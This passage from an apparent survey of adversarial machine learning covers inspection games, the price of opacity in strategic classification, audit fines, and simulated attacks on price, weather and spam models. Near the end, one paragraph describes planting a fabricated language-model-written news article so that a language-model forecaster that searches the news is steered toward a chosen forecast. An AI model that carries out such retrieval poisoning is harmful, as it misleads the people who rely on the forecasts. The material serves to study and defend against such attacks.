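Hiding the odds too would not reduce the forecaster's loss below 1.75 against the worst-case attacker. The attacker could lower Wednesday's price by 0.73 and raise Thursday's by 0.68, so that α_W² is about 0.54 and α_T² about 0.46. The forecaster would then lose 3.25 × 0.54 if he inspected Thursday and 3.81 × 0.46 if he inspected Wednesday, both about 1.75. She can therefore guarantee this loss without knowing his odds, and he can keep it from going higher even if he publishes them.

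John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' guarantees are always equal if a game is zero-sum, each side has finitely many moves, and both may randomize. This is the *minimax theorem*. In the insurer's game, an opponent who only wants to increase the insurer's loss can falsify age 60% of the time and credit history 40% of the time. The insurer then loses an average of $120 whichever answer it verifies, the same average loss it can guarantee by publishing its own odds.

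Games with real attackers are usually not zero-sum. For such games, von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010) that, apart from complications over ties, a leader who publicly commits to the best odds for randomizing its moves does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), gave an efficient way to find those odds. For each reply the follower might make, the leader finds the best odds among those that make that reply optimal for her. It then commits to whichever of these odds give it the best result. The table applies this method to the second insurance applicant, who can lie about her age for $20 of effort or forge a credit history for $10, and falsifies at most one answer.

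| Applicant's reply | Chance of verifying age that makes it her best reply | Insurer's lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify age | 38% or less | $124 |
| Falsify credit history | 38% or more | $114 |
| Tell the truth | None | Not possible |

If the insurer publishes its odds of checking each item, it should verify age slightly more than 38% of the time, so that the applicant prefers to forge her credit history. The insurer then loses about $114, roughly $6 less than the $120 it would lose in equilibrium if both sides moved at once.

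Publishing the odds works only if the applicant believes them. Once the insurer expects a forged credit history, it is tempted to depart from the published odds and verify credit history every time. An applicant who suspected this would lie about her age instead. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing the insurer's past draws with its published odds.

To choose the best odds, the insurer also has to know what the applicant gains from each lie. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that finding these odds is NP-hard when the follower may be of many types. A defender who knows only what the attacker is able to do can still publish the minimax odds, which cap its expected loss against every type.

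### When secrecy hurts the defender

Hiding a model can make its decisions less accurate if the defender designed it for people who know how it works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies a lender that expects applicants to inflate their scores and raises its cutoff to compensate. The lender keeps the cutoff secret, so applicants estimate it from other people's results. The *price of opacity* is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the true cutoff.

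Suppose applicants with a true score of 0 or more are good risks, and that anyone will raise their score by up to 2 points to be accepted. A cutoff of 2 then separates good and bad risks perfectly if applicants know it. If they think it is 1.9, the lender rejects all good risks with true scores below 2, because those below 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9 and those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing, thinking they have already passed. If applicants think the cutoff is 2.1, the lender wrongly rejects only those with true scores between 0 and 0.1, who think they cannot reach it.

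If true scores follow a standard normal distribution, the lender misclassifies 48% of applicants when they underestimate the cutoff by 0.1, and 4% when they overestimate it by 0.1. Ghalme and colleagues simulated this population, with each applicant estimating the cutoff from a sample of results. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points for very small samples. It leveled off at about 30 points once samples reached around 100 results, even though the estimates were by then very accurate.

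They also proved a general condition for the price to be positive. Let E be the share of applicants whose outcome depends on whether the rule is public. The lender would accept all of them under a public rule and rejects all of them under a secret one. Let e be its error rate under the public rule. The bad risks in E are errors under the public rule, so they make up at most e of the applicants. Secrecy corrects those errors but adds an error for every good risk in E, of whom there are at least E − e. The price is therefore at least

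(E − e) − e = E − 2e

Secrecy thus makes the lender less accurate whenever the share of applicants whose outcome it changes is more than twice the lender's error rate under a public rule.

Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending platform, with the platform's own risk scores as the true labels. They calculated how each applicant would alter six features, such as available credit and number of credit inquiries. Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, the hidden rule rejected about half of the good risks whom a public rule would have accepted.

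The platform's records also showed who knew whom, so the researchers could model each applicant as learning about the rule from her own contacts. One applicant would have been approved with her true features. But most of her contacts had been refused, which gave her such a distorted idea of the rule that she changed her features and the lender rejected her. Secrecy especially harmed people with few or unrepresentative contacts. The features and contacts were real, but the responses were simulated, so the study does not show that real borrowers behave this way.

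The price of opacity can also be negative, as Ghalme and colleagues point out. Suppose the lender in the first example ignores manipulation and sets its cutoff at 0. If it publishes this cutoff, bad risks with scores from −2 to 0 inflate their scores and get loans, so the lender misjudges 48% of applicants. If applicants neither know the cutoff nor try to guess it, the lender makes no mistakes. Secrecy therefore helps a lender that expects honest scores, though it hurts one whose cutoff relies on applicants manipulating their scores in a particular way.

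The mileage insurer that uses a weight of 2 to offset lying has the same problem. If someone who drives 10,000 miles thinks the weight is 1, she reports 8,000 miles, and the insurer predicts $1,600 instead of the correct $1,000.

The defender in the 2017 model does not rely on any particular response, so hiding the model cannot push its loss above the bound.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

The usual argument for secrecy is that it makes attacks harder. Papernot and colleagues write that the success of an attack on a finished model depends largely on how much the attacker knows about it. An attacker who can't see the model has to collect examples of its predictions, and perhaps train a surrogate model on them. An insurance formula with fifty weights and a base premium has 51 unknown numbers, so she needs at least 51 exact quotes to work them out. That takes time, and a long series of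 similar applications may attract attention.

But someone only has to work out each model once. Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument about ciphers. Some experts thought a cipher only needed to resist the enemy for three or four hours, because wartime orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Similarly, the first person to work out a fixed predictor can share what they learned with everyone else who wants to deceive it.

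Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

The benefit of hiding a model therefore depends on how long the defender keeps using it. If attackers need three months to work out the model and the defender replaces it every month, secrecy may give good protection. Attackers have far more time to learn a model that stays in use for years. Experiments on image classifiers and the history of published scoring rules give some evidence of how large these effects are in practice.

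A random draw is much easier to replace than a model. The forecaster can make a new one every week, and learning last week's draw doesn't help the attacker. Kerckhoffs thought an army could not count on changing its keys during a long campaign, but the forecaster has an easier task because he doesn't have to send his draw to anyone else.

### Audits that punish false answers

The inspections described so far only correct false answers. An applicant caught lying loses only the effort she put into the lie, so she may as well try. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik add a fine. Their example is an agency that gives out housing or loans using a public scoring rule based partly on what people say about themselves. The agency announces its audit policy, people submit their answers, and the agency then checks some of them.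 Anyone it catches lying gets nothing and pays the fine.

If the benefit is worth 1, the fine is c and the chance of an audit is φ, a lie that would otherwise succeed gains

1 − (1 + c)φ

A liar who gets caught loses the benefit and pays the fine, so φ multiplies 1 + c. To remove the incentive to lie, the agency would have to audit everyone if there were no fine, but only 20% if the fine were four times the benefit.

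Estornell and colleagues prove that when everyone above a cutoff gets the benefit, the agency should audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it passes the cutoff and the person's true answers might not have. Lying takes no effort in this model, so if the agency audited some suspicious reports less often than others, people who lie would submit those. The agency need not audit a report that it knows is true, and it should always audit one that must be false.

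When more reports are suspicious, each one is less likely to be audited. With 20 audits, a fine of four times the benefit is enough if there are 100 suspicious reports, but it has to be nine times the benefit if there are 200.

Fines also help when an applicant can falsify every answer at once, a case in which a hidden draw gained nothing. Suppose the insurer verifies one answer on each form, age 43% of the time and credit history 57%, and charges $220 if the answer is false. The second insurance applicant now tells the truth, because she expects to lose $0.60 by lying about her age, $6.40 by forging her credit history, and $7 by doing both.

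Fines still leave the minimax bound unchanged. The insurer can set a deterrent fine only if it knows roughly what a lie is worth to the applicant and can make her pay, which it may be unable to do if she applies under a stolen identity.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the defender choose the classifier, the audit rate for each feature and the penalty. In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3 or overstate her assets for 0.2. Getting caught costs her 2, including the loss of the loan. If the lender checks 5% of claims, overstating her assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she does that. If it checks 40%, this cost rises to 1.0, and she earns the credential. Checking 15% of income claims and 20% of asset claims would be just enough to remove the advantage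 of lying.

Audits beyond that level deter nobody and can lead to false accusations against honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the lender and the public may want different policies even if they agree on how much lying to deter. Applicants respond only to the audit rate multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, so a lender can save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely. A lender that does not bear the harm of false accusations will choose the highest penalty the law allows. A planner who counts that harm may prefer more audits with milder penalties.

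Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also argue that hiding the audit rates can't improve deterrence in their model. Applicants would act on their own estimate of the rate, which the authors assume is no higher than the true rate. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If applicants thought the lender checked 40% of claims when it checked only 5%, publishing the true rate would encourage them to lie.

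## Simulated attacks on price forecasts and spam filters

How much an inspection helps depends heavily on the model. In the price example, inspecting Thursday cuts the worst-case loss by about half. In 2017, Alfeld and colleagues found much larger reductions for models they fitted to real prices.

### Ten futures markets

The researchers used daily settlement prices from ten futures markets: gold, silver, platinum, palladium, natural gas, rough rice, eurodollars, the Russian ruble, the Nasdaq 100 and Brazil's Ibovespa index. For each market, they took about a month of prices, subtracted the average, and fitted an *autoregressive* model, which forecasts each price as a weighted sum of the five before it. The model forecast the next seven days one at a time, as in the price example. The attacker could alter all five input prices, as long as the squares of the changes added up to at most 1,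 and the forecaster could inspect one day.

Alfeld and colleagues used their singular-value formula to compute the worst-case loss if the forecaster inspected no days, one random day, or the best single day. Inspecting the best day cut the loss by 78% for the ruble and by more than 97% for silver, with the other markets in between. In all ten markets, the best day to inspect was the last, which also had the largest weight in the model.

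A model that repeats the last price shows why. If the attacker adds 1 to the last price, all seven forecasts rise by 1 and the forecaster loses 7. Changing the other four prices has no effect. Inspecting the last day therefore reduces the worst-case loss to zero, while inspecting any other day leaves it at 7. A forecaster who picked a day at random would choose the last day one time in five, for an average loss of 5.6.

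Daily prices tend to stay close to the previous day's, so a fitted model often resembles this rule, with some weight on earlier prices. The table gives worst-case losses over seven days for three models that use only two prices. The weights are invented, but the losses are calculated from the 2017 formula.

| Weight on last price | Weight on price before | No inspection | Inspect last day | Inspect day before |
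|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.04 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 0.42 | 1.81 |

Inspecting the last day cuts the loss by 81% even in the third model, whose weights are nearly equal. The last price has more influence than its weight alone would give it, because the model uses it directly in more forecasts. A five-day model uses the last price directly in the first five forecasts, but the oldest price only in the first.

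The market losses were calculated from a formula, and real prices were used only to set the models' weights. Five weights estimated from about twenty trading days are imprecise, so another month's data might have given different percentages.

The choice of day is probably more reliable than the percentages. The experiments assume that the attacker can move every day's price equally far, but a real forecaster would not know whether this is true. In the original price example, a 10% error in this assumption reverses the choice. In the third model above, the last day remains the right choice unless the attacker can move the earlier price about twice as far as the last one, and in the second model, unless she can move it almost nine times as far.

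The game also covers only one forecast. A forecaster who makes a new forecast every day, and always inspects the newest price, will have verified all five prices by the fifth day. The attacker could then do harm only if she could change prices the forecaster had already inspected.

### Random models and simple rules

The market results suggest two shortcuts: inspect the day with the largest absolute weight, or the last day. Alfeld and colleagues tested both on 10,000 random five-day models. They drew each weight from a standard normal distribution and kept only *stationary* models, in which the effect of a single shock dies away.

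| Result | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Day with the largest weight was best | 55% |
| Last day was best | 49% |
| Both rules were right | 29% |
| Neither rule was right | 24% |
| Both rules picked the same day | 31% |

When the two rules picked the same day, that day was nearly always the best. When they disagreed, the day with the largest weight was best in about 38% of models, the last day in about 29%, and some other day in the rest.

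The rules agreed in all ten markets, so the random models are a poor guide to price forecasts. The chance that ten random models would all have their largest weight on the last day is less than 1 in 100,000. The random models are more useful as a warning about other kinds of data. If a utility forecasts electricity demand for the next seven days by repeating last week's figures, each false figure spoils only one forecast. Inspecting a single day then doesn't lower the worst-case loss, because the attacker can falsify another day instead.

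The percentages also measure only how often a rule finds the best day, not how much the worst-case loss rises when it misses that day. In the price example, choosing the wrong day raises this loss by only 17%.

Alfeld and colleagues then looked at models that forecast Friday and Saturday from Wednesday and Thursday. They tried every pair of weights from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.01, and colored each pair black if inspecting Thursday was better and white if inspecting Wednesday was. The black area looked roughly like a pair of bat wings. Its edges were curved, so the best day to inspect was not always the one with the larger weight. If it were, the edges would be two straight lines forming an X.

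The exact edge follows from a short calculation that the paper doesn't include. Let a be the weight on the latest price and b the weight on the one before. Then

Friday = aT + bW

Saturday = (a² + b)T + abW

A unit change to Thursday's price causes a loss of a² + (a² + b)², and a unit change to Wednesday's causes a loss of b² + a²b². The forecaster should inspect the day that can do more harm. Subtracting the second loss from the first leaves a²[2 + a² − (b − 1)²], so Thursday is the better choice when

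(b − 1)² − a² < 2

The edge of this region is a hyperbola. The running example has a = 1.5 and b = −1, which gives 1.75. This is just below 2, so small changes in the assumptions reversed the choice.

If b is between about −0.41 and 2.41, Thursday is the better day to inspect for any nonzero a. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, Wednesday's price has four times the weight of Thursday's in Friday's forecast, but the forecaster should still inspect Thursday, because its price is two days old when he forecasts Saturday and then gets the larger weight. A strongly negative b can reverse this. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.8, a false Thursday price pushes Saturday's forecast one way directly and the other way through Friday's forecast. The two effects partly cancel, so he should inspect Wednesday.

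For longer forecasts, Alfeld and colleagues found other shapes, which depended on whether the number of days was odd or even. They left explaining this to later work and doubted that any simple rule would always find the best day.

### Attackers with a target

The 2017 losses are for the worst-case attacker. In their 2016 paper, Alfeld and colleagues simulated attackers who wanted particular forecasts, and compared three ways to choose an attack. The optimal attacker solved the full optimization problem. The random attacker tried 100 random perturbations and kept the best. The greedy attacker chose the best change to the last price, then to the price before it, and so on, without revising earlier choices.

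Each attacker could change each of five prices by up to a third of a unit, and tried to bring seven forecasts close to a target. Over 1,000 random models, the optimal attacker came much closer to her targets than the other two did. When the researchers instead tried 1,000 targets on each of four models, her advantage varied, and for some models it was unclear whether she gained much. A defender therefore can't assume that a crude attack will do little harm.

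Some targets are impossible for any attacker to achieve because the forecasts depend on one another. In one of the paper's examples, the model forecasts the next price by multiplying the latest price by 0.5 and subtracting 0.6 times the price before it. If an attacker gets it to forecast 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, it must forecast 4.4 for Friday, so she cannot also make Friday's forecast 10.

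They also fitted a five-day model to 2014 natural gas prices and used it to forecast ten days. One attacker wanted the forecast to rise by 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted it to fall by the same amount on those days. Both could only raise past prices, by a total of at most 0.1. The first got very close to the best forecast the model could give her. The second produced the later dip but largely failed to produce the earlier one. The model could have forecast both dips, but only from prices outside her limits. A limit on attacks may thus protect a forecaster well from people who want low forecasts but poorly from people who want high ones.

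### Attacks on neural forecasters

Researchers have since attacked forecasters built from neural networks. In an early example, *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020), Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues attacked models that forecast the probabilities of a range of outcomes in stock trading and electricity use. No general formula gives the worst attack on such a network, so researchers search for damaging perturbations by computer.

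Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six large models that forecast new kinds of data without further training. The models' parameters stayed fixed, as in the 2017 game. The data came from eight sources, including traffic, electricity, weather and sales. One attack program had access to a model's parameters, while another could only submit inputs and see the forecasts. For the four models on which they report both attacks, the table gives the increase in forecast error as a multiple of the ordinary error, so a value of 1 means the error doubled.

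| Model | Attacker reads the parameters | Attacker sees only forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |

The results are averages that include some generous limits on the attacker, although Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as subtle. On data scaled to a variance of 1, the loosest limit let the attacker move every reading by one standard deviation.

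On all eight datasets, the attacker who could read TimeMoE's parameters did less damage than the one who could not. The first attacker could have copied the second, so the program simulating the first must have missed stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's design disrupts the slopes that the program follows. They also found that attackers with targets sometimes did worse under looser limits, which cannot happen to an attacker who always makes the best move. For a neural network, a simulated attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the 2017 formula gives the exact maximum for a linear model.

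The readings closest to the forecast were usually the most vulnerable, as the last day was in the futures markets. Moirai was partly an exception. It was sensitive to particular positions in the input, possibly because it processes readings in blocks. Giving a model more past data improved its ordinary forecasts but also gave the attacker more to alter. When the attacker could alter half the readings, extending the input from 128 readings to 512 increased the error more than sevenfold.

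Simulated attacks can also make the danger look greater than it is. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that existing attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input sample. But when a forecaster uses the last five prices every day, Tuesday's price appears in several samples. A real attacker who has reported a false price for Tuesday may have to keep to it, even if a different one would suit her better the next day. *INTARG* (2026) studies attacks generated in real time, which is closer to the position of someone who must act before all the data is in.

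Weather forecasting comes closest to meeting the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model whose parameters are public. By altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, they made it forecast hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain that were not coming. They also made it forecast that Hurricane Katrina would miss New Orleans. Under ideal conditions, a detector caught fewer than 3.1% of the attacks.

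Their attacker's limits are based on how forecasters collect weather data. She can change fewer values than one polar-orbiting satellite supplies, and her changes must average zero for each variable and stay within the normal noise of the measurements. Several governments operate nearly a hundred such satellites in total, so if forecasters verified the data from one, an attacker could still use many others. However, the researchers altered the model's input grid directly and did not simulate how forecasters combine a false satellite reading with readings from other sources. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also steered AI weather forecasts toward chosen targets with small changes to the starting conditions.

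*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts meter readings so that a power company makes bad trades in the energy market. The proposed defense looks for suspicious readings and repairs them, whereas an inspection verifies a reading whether or not it looks suspicious.

The attacker's limits are hardest to specify when the forecaster is a language model that reads the news, because anyone can publish almost any article. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), the attacker has a language model write a news story of 350 to 500 words that supports the forecast she wants, then plants it in the collection that the forecaster searches. She needs no access to the forecaster. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that one fabricated article can change the forecasts of such systems. However, its measure of success is broader than the defender's loss in the 2017 model. It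 also counts an attack as a success when the forecast already agreed with the attacker and stays on her side, even though the defender may have lost nothing.

### Spam filters and later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on real messages instead of simulated attacks. They used four collections of email, sorted by date:

| Collection | Messages | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
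| Public mailing lists, with spam added | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| TREC 2007, a standard test set | 75,496 | A few months in 2007 |

They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, and repeated this 20 times with different samples. They divided the later mail into 20 periods and scored the filters on each. The score combined the share of flagged messages that were spam with the share of spam that the filter caught. They compared each pair of filters 80 times and recorded a win whenever one did significantly better than the other in a given period. The table totals each filter's results against all the others.

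| Filter | Assumption about senders | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | Have their own aims, can't see the filter | 288 | 41 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | Have their own aims, see the filter | 243 | 62 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | Want low scores, see the filter | 198 | 105 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | Do the most harm by rescaling features | 188 | 108 |
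| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | Do the most harm, see the filter | 117 | 198 |
| Logistic regression | Don't change their mail | 58 | 253 |
| Support vector machine | Don't change their mail | 28 | 353 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasize that the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss won more often than it lost against every rival. But it beat the Nash filter only 16 times and lost to it 14 times, and the Nash filter had the better record overall. The Nash filter never lost to either of the ordinary filters at the bottom of the table, while the Stackelberg filter lost to them 11 times.

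This result is less surprising because the spammers wrote their messages to get past the filters in use at the time and never saw the ones in the experiment. The mail therefore fit the Nash filter's assumption that senders can't see the filter, not the Stackelberg filters' assumption that they can. The experiment supports preparing for mail to change, but it does not test what happens when a defender publishes its filter and spammers study it.

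On the TREC collection, most filters did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think the mail changed too little in such a short period for the game models to gain much. The game models' advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training set grew from 50 messages to 3,200.

The tests also give only mixed support to the claim that worst-case planning is too pessimistic. The Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss did badly, but the support vector machine for invariances, which also assumes the worst case, did almost as well as the Stackelberg filter with linear loss. The two worst-case filters differ in the changes they allow an attacker to make, so how the attacker's limits are modelled may matter more than whether the filter assumes the worst case.

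Brückner and Scheffer also calculated how their simulated senders would change the training messages. With the lowest penalty on changes, the senders added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, but added 1.4 to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.6. With the highest penalty, they changed fewer than two words per spam message and did not change legitimate messages. This fits the common-sense view that honest senders have little reason to adapt to a filter. Comparing these changes with those in the later spam would have tested the model of the attacker more directly.

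### Wine scores, house prices and blog comments

In regression, most tests use real records and simulated attackers. Wang and colleagues used 1,599 red wines with quality scores out of 10. A "modest" producer wanted every wine that scored below 6 to get a 6, and a "severe" one wanted every wine to get at least an 8. They also used 52,397 blog records, with attackers who wanted the model to predict 5 or 10 fewer comments than a post received. The exact methods for solving the least-squares game had lower average errors than ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights and, on the wine data, also beat Brückner and Scheffer's approximate method. But the simulated attackers had the same aims and penalties for altering data that the game assumes. The tests therefore show that solving the game exactly reduces error when its assumptions are true, but provide little evidence about how the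 methods perform otherwise.

Benfield and colleagues varied the attackers more. They used data on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, set aside a fifth of each for testing, and falsified 10% of the test records. The attacker behind each falsified record wanted a prediction two standard deviations above the true value, and each had a different limit on how much the record could change. The pessimistic model had the smallest error when its simulated attacker could alter only one training record for wine, or two for houses. When the attacker could alter many more, the model's error rose to about that of ordinary regression.

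Three features of the test limit what a surveyor could conclude from it. The house results depend on only about eight falsified records out of 83. The researchers found the best number of training records by comparing errors on the attacked test data, which a defender does not have before publishing. According to their formula, the liars responded to an initial set of weights rather than those of the final model they were trying to deceive.

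Benfield and colleagues also used the simulated attacks to suggest which features need checking. The attacker barely changed the wines' chloride content, which they took as a sign that chlorides are easy to exploit and may deserve more scrutiny. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, however, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a small change would suggest that chlorides are of little use to her. Benfield and colleagues limit changes differently, so the changes in their test may not be exactly proportional to the weights.

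## Inferring the attacker from observed attacks

Most of these tests used attackers whose aims the researchers had chosen. A defender with records of real attacks could instead try to estimate the attacker's aims from them. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) presents a method for doing this. It reverses the 2017 paper's calculation of an attacker's best perturbation by starting with perturbations and looking for an attacker who would have chosen them.

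### The fitting problem

Choi and colleagues describe an attacker by her *knowledge* (the model she thinks the defender uses, which may be wrong), her *capability* (her feasible set) and her *objective* (what she tries to maximize).

For a linear predictor, they assume an attacker much like the worst-case attacker of the 2017 paper. She chooses α to maximize

(M′α)ᵀW(M′α), subject to αᵀCα ≤ c²

Here M′ is the attacker's estimate of the defender's matrix, and W holds her own weights on shifts in the predictions. Her knowledge is M′, her capability is C and c, and her objective is W.

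The defender has k observed perturbations α₁, …, αₖ and the true inputs x₁, …, xₖ that the attacker altered. It looks for the knowledge, capability and objective that minimize

the sum over i of ‖αᵢ − α_opt(xᵢ)‖

where α_opt(xᵢ) is the best attack on input xᵢ for an attacker with those three components. This is a bilevel problem with the defender on the outside. Each time the defender's program adjusts its guess about the attacker, it has to solve her problem again for all k inputs.

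### Many attackers, one attack

Choi and colleagues prove that this search has no unique answer for a linear predictor. If we fix any two of the three components, some value of the third makes the observed attack optimal. They call this *non-identifiability*.

Suppose a utility forecasts electricity demand in a northern and a southern district, and each forecast equals the figure the district's factory reports. An attacker raises the northern report by 1 and leaves the southern one alone. The table lists three attackers who would do this. Each has a maximum change for each report, and she can make either change in full but not both at once.

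| Attacker | Forecast shift she expects per unit (north, south) | Largest change (north, south) | Her weights on squared shifts (north, south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares more about the north | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Has less control over southern data | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Underestimates the effect of southern data | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The difference between them matters if the utility starts inspecting the northern report. All three then switch to altering the southern one. The first and third change it by 1, for a squared loss of 1, while the second can change it by only 0.5, for a squared loss of 0.25. A defender can therefore explain every past attack perfectly and still misjudge the effect of its next inspection.

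The proof uses the formula for the worst attack on a linear predictor. With W = VᵀV and C = GᵀG, the attack α is optimal if VM′G⁻¹ stretches the direction Gα/c more than any other. Let N be any matrix that stretches this direction the most. The attacker's objective explains the attack if V = NGM′⁻¹, and her knowledge explains it if M′ = V⁻¹NG, since either choice gives VM′G⁻¹ = N. Both explanations require the attack to reach her limit, because an attacker of this kind always does.

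The first step also requires M′ to have an inverse, a condition that appears in the proof but not in the theorem. Without it, the claim can fail. For example, if an insurer's model predicts a single premium, M′ has one row and W is a single positive number, which doesn't affect the attacker's choice. Her knowledge and capability then determine her best attack except for its sign, so no objective can explain any other attack. The claim does hold whenever every possible perturbation changes at least one prediction, which requires at least as many predictions as inputs.

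To explain the observed attack by the attacker's capability, Choi and colleagues set C = M′ᵀWM′. The attacker's limit then applies to the same quantity she wants to maximize, so every attack that uses the full limit is equally good, and the observed attack is only tied for best. Adding a small penalty on changes perpendicular to α would break the tie in favor of the observed attack.

### Reconstruction and recovery

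Because of this result, Choi and colleagues measure two kinds of success. *Reconstruction* means finding an attacker who behaves like the real one, and *recovery* means finding the real one's components. The reconstruction score is 1 if the inferred attacker reproduces the attacks perfectly and 0 if she does no better than the attacker the defender assumed before seeing any attacks. They count a reconstruction score of 0.95 or more as a success. The recovery score is 1 if the estimate is as good as knowing the true component, 0 if it is only as close to the truth as the initial guess, and negative if it is further away.

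The researchers tried to recover one component at a time. On linear models, reconstruction was almost perfect, but recovery was poor unless the model had very few inputs. The table gives recovery scores on synthetic data. To make capability easier to recover, they supplied the eigenvalues of C, which set the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, so the program only had to find the axes' directions.

| Inputs | Angles needed to orient the ellipsoid | Capability recovery | Objective recovery |
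|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The number of angles helps explain the drop in capability scores. An attack on 16 inputs is a list of 16 numbers, far too few to determine 120 angles. Watching more attacks doesn't help, because the best attack on a linear predictor is the same for every input.

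The results on real data were worse, even though the inferred attackers reproduced the attacks perfectly for linear models of an energy dataset with 8 features and a breast cancer dataset with 30. The capability scores were about −5 to −6 for energy and −11.7 for breast cancer, so the defender's initial guess was much closer to the attacker's true capability than the inferred estimate was.

Polynomial models also use squares and products of the inputs, so the effect of a perturbation depends on the input, and the defender can learn something new from each attack. Suppose the utility's forecasts are the squares of the two factory reports. An attacker who cares about both districts equally, and can make only small changes, alters whichever report is larger, because a change there shifts the forecast more. If she gives the northern shift twice the weight, she alters the northern report until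 the southern one is about 1.41 times as large. The defender can estimate her weights by watching where she switches. An attacker with less control over southern data might switch at the same point, but the defender could distinguish her by her smaller changes in the south.

On synthetic polynomial models with up to 16 inputs, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's objective almost perfectly and her capability with scores of 0.99 to 1.00. Her knowledge was harder to recover, with scores of 0.46 to 0.50 for 12 inputs and 0.64 to 0.72 for 16. With 12 inputs, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely raised the knowledge score. This may be partly because some features of an attacker's model never affect what she does. For example, if she only wants the largest possible shift, doubling every weight in her model leaves her best attack unchanged.

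Real data again gave weaker results. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the polynomial model scored 0.87 to 0.95 for the objective but only 0.19 to 0.49 for capability. Its knowledge score was 0.31 in the paper's table and 0.38 in its text. On the breast cancer data, the capability score was −4.4. The synthetic scores are also somewhat inflated, because for each setting the researchers reported the best version of their method among those that reproduced the attacks, whereas for real data they reported the median over all trials.

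*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) argues that imperfect play is more informative than perfect play, so an attacker who makes mistakes may be easier to identify. A perfect best response shows only which action the follower likes most, but if she chooses two actions about equally often, she probably values them about equally. If the utility's attacker occasionally altered the southern report, how often she did so would be a clue to how much she cared about the south.

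### Defending against the inferred attacker

A defender may not need to find the true attacker if preparing for a similar one protects well enough. Choi and colleagues tested this with *adversarial regularization*, which trains a model to resist simulated attacks. They trained separate models against the attacker they initially assumed, the attacker they inferred and the true attacker. Their *defense gain* is the improvement from using the inferred attacker, as a share of the improvement from using the true one. Both improvements are relative to the model trained against the assumed attacker.

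| Inferred component | Model and data | Improvement with the true attacker | Defense gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Linear, energy | 0.14 | 99–100% |
| Knowledge | Linear, digits | 0.065 | 95–97% |
| Knowledge | Linear, breast cancer | 0.04 | 89–99% |
| Knowledge | Polynomial, digits | 0.03 | 100% |
| Objective | Polynomial, digits | 0.02–0.03 | 72–105% |

For energy, the improvement is measured in R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. For the others, it is measured in the probability the model gives to the correct class.

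In the most striking case, the linear model of the digits, the knowledge recovery score was only 0.07 to 0.13, but the inferred attacker still gave at least 95% of the possible improvement. Training depends on the attacker's perturbations, which can be right even if the explanation for them is wrong. The observed attacks also provided information about objectives, since the defense gain was only 15–20% when the program received the eigenvalues of W but no attacks.

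However, most of these percentages are shares of small improvements. Even knowing the attacker's true objective raised the probability of the correct class by only two or three percentage points, so a little noise could explain a figure of 105%. Choi and colleagues could not measure the benefit of inferring capability, because knowing the true capability generally improved the defense by less than 0.02.

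### Whether a fixed predictor's owner could use it

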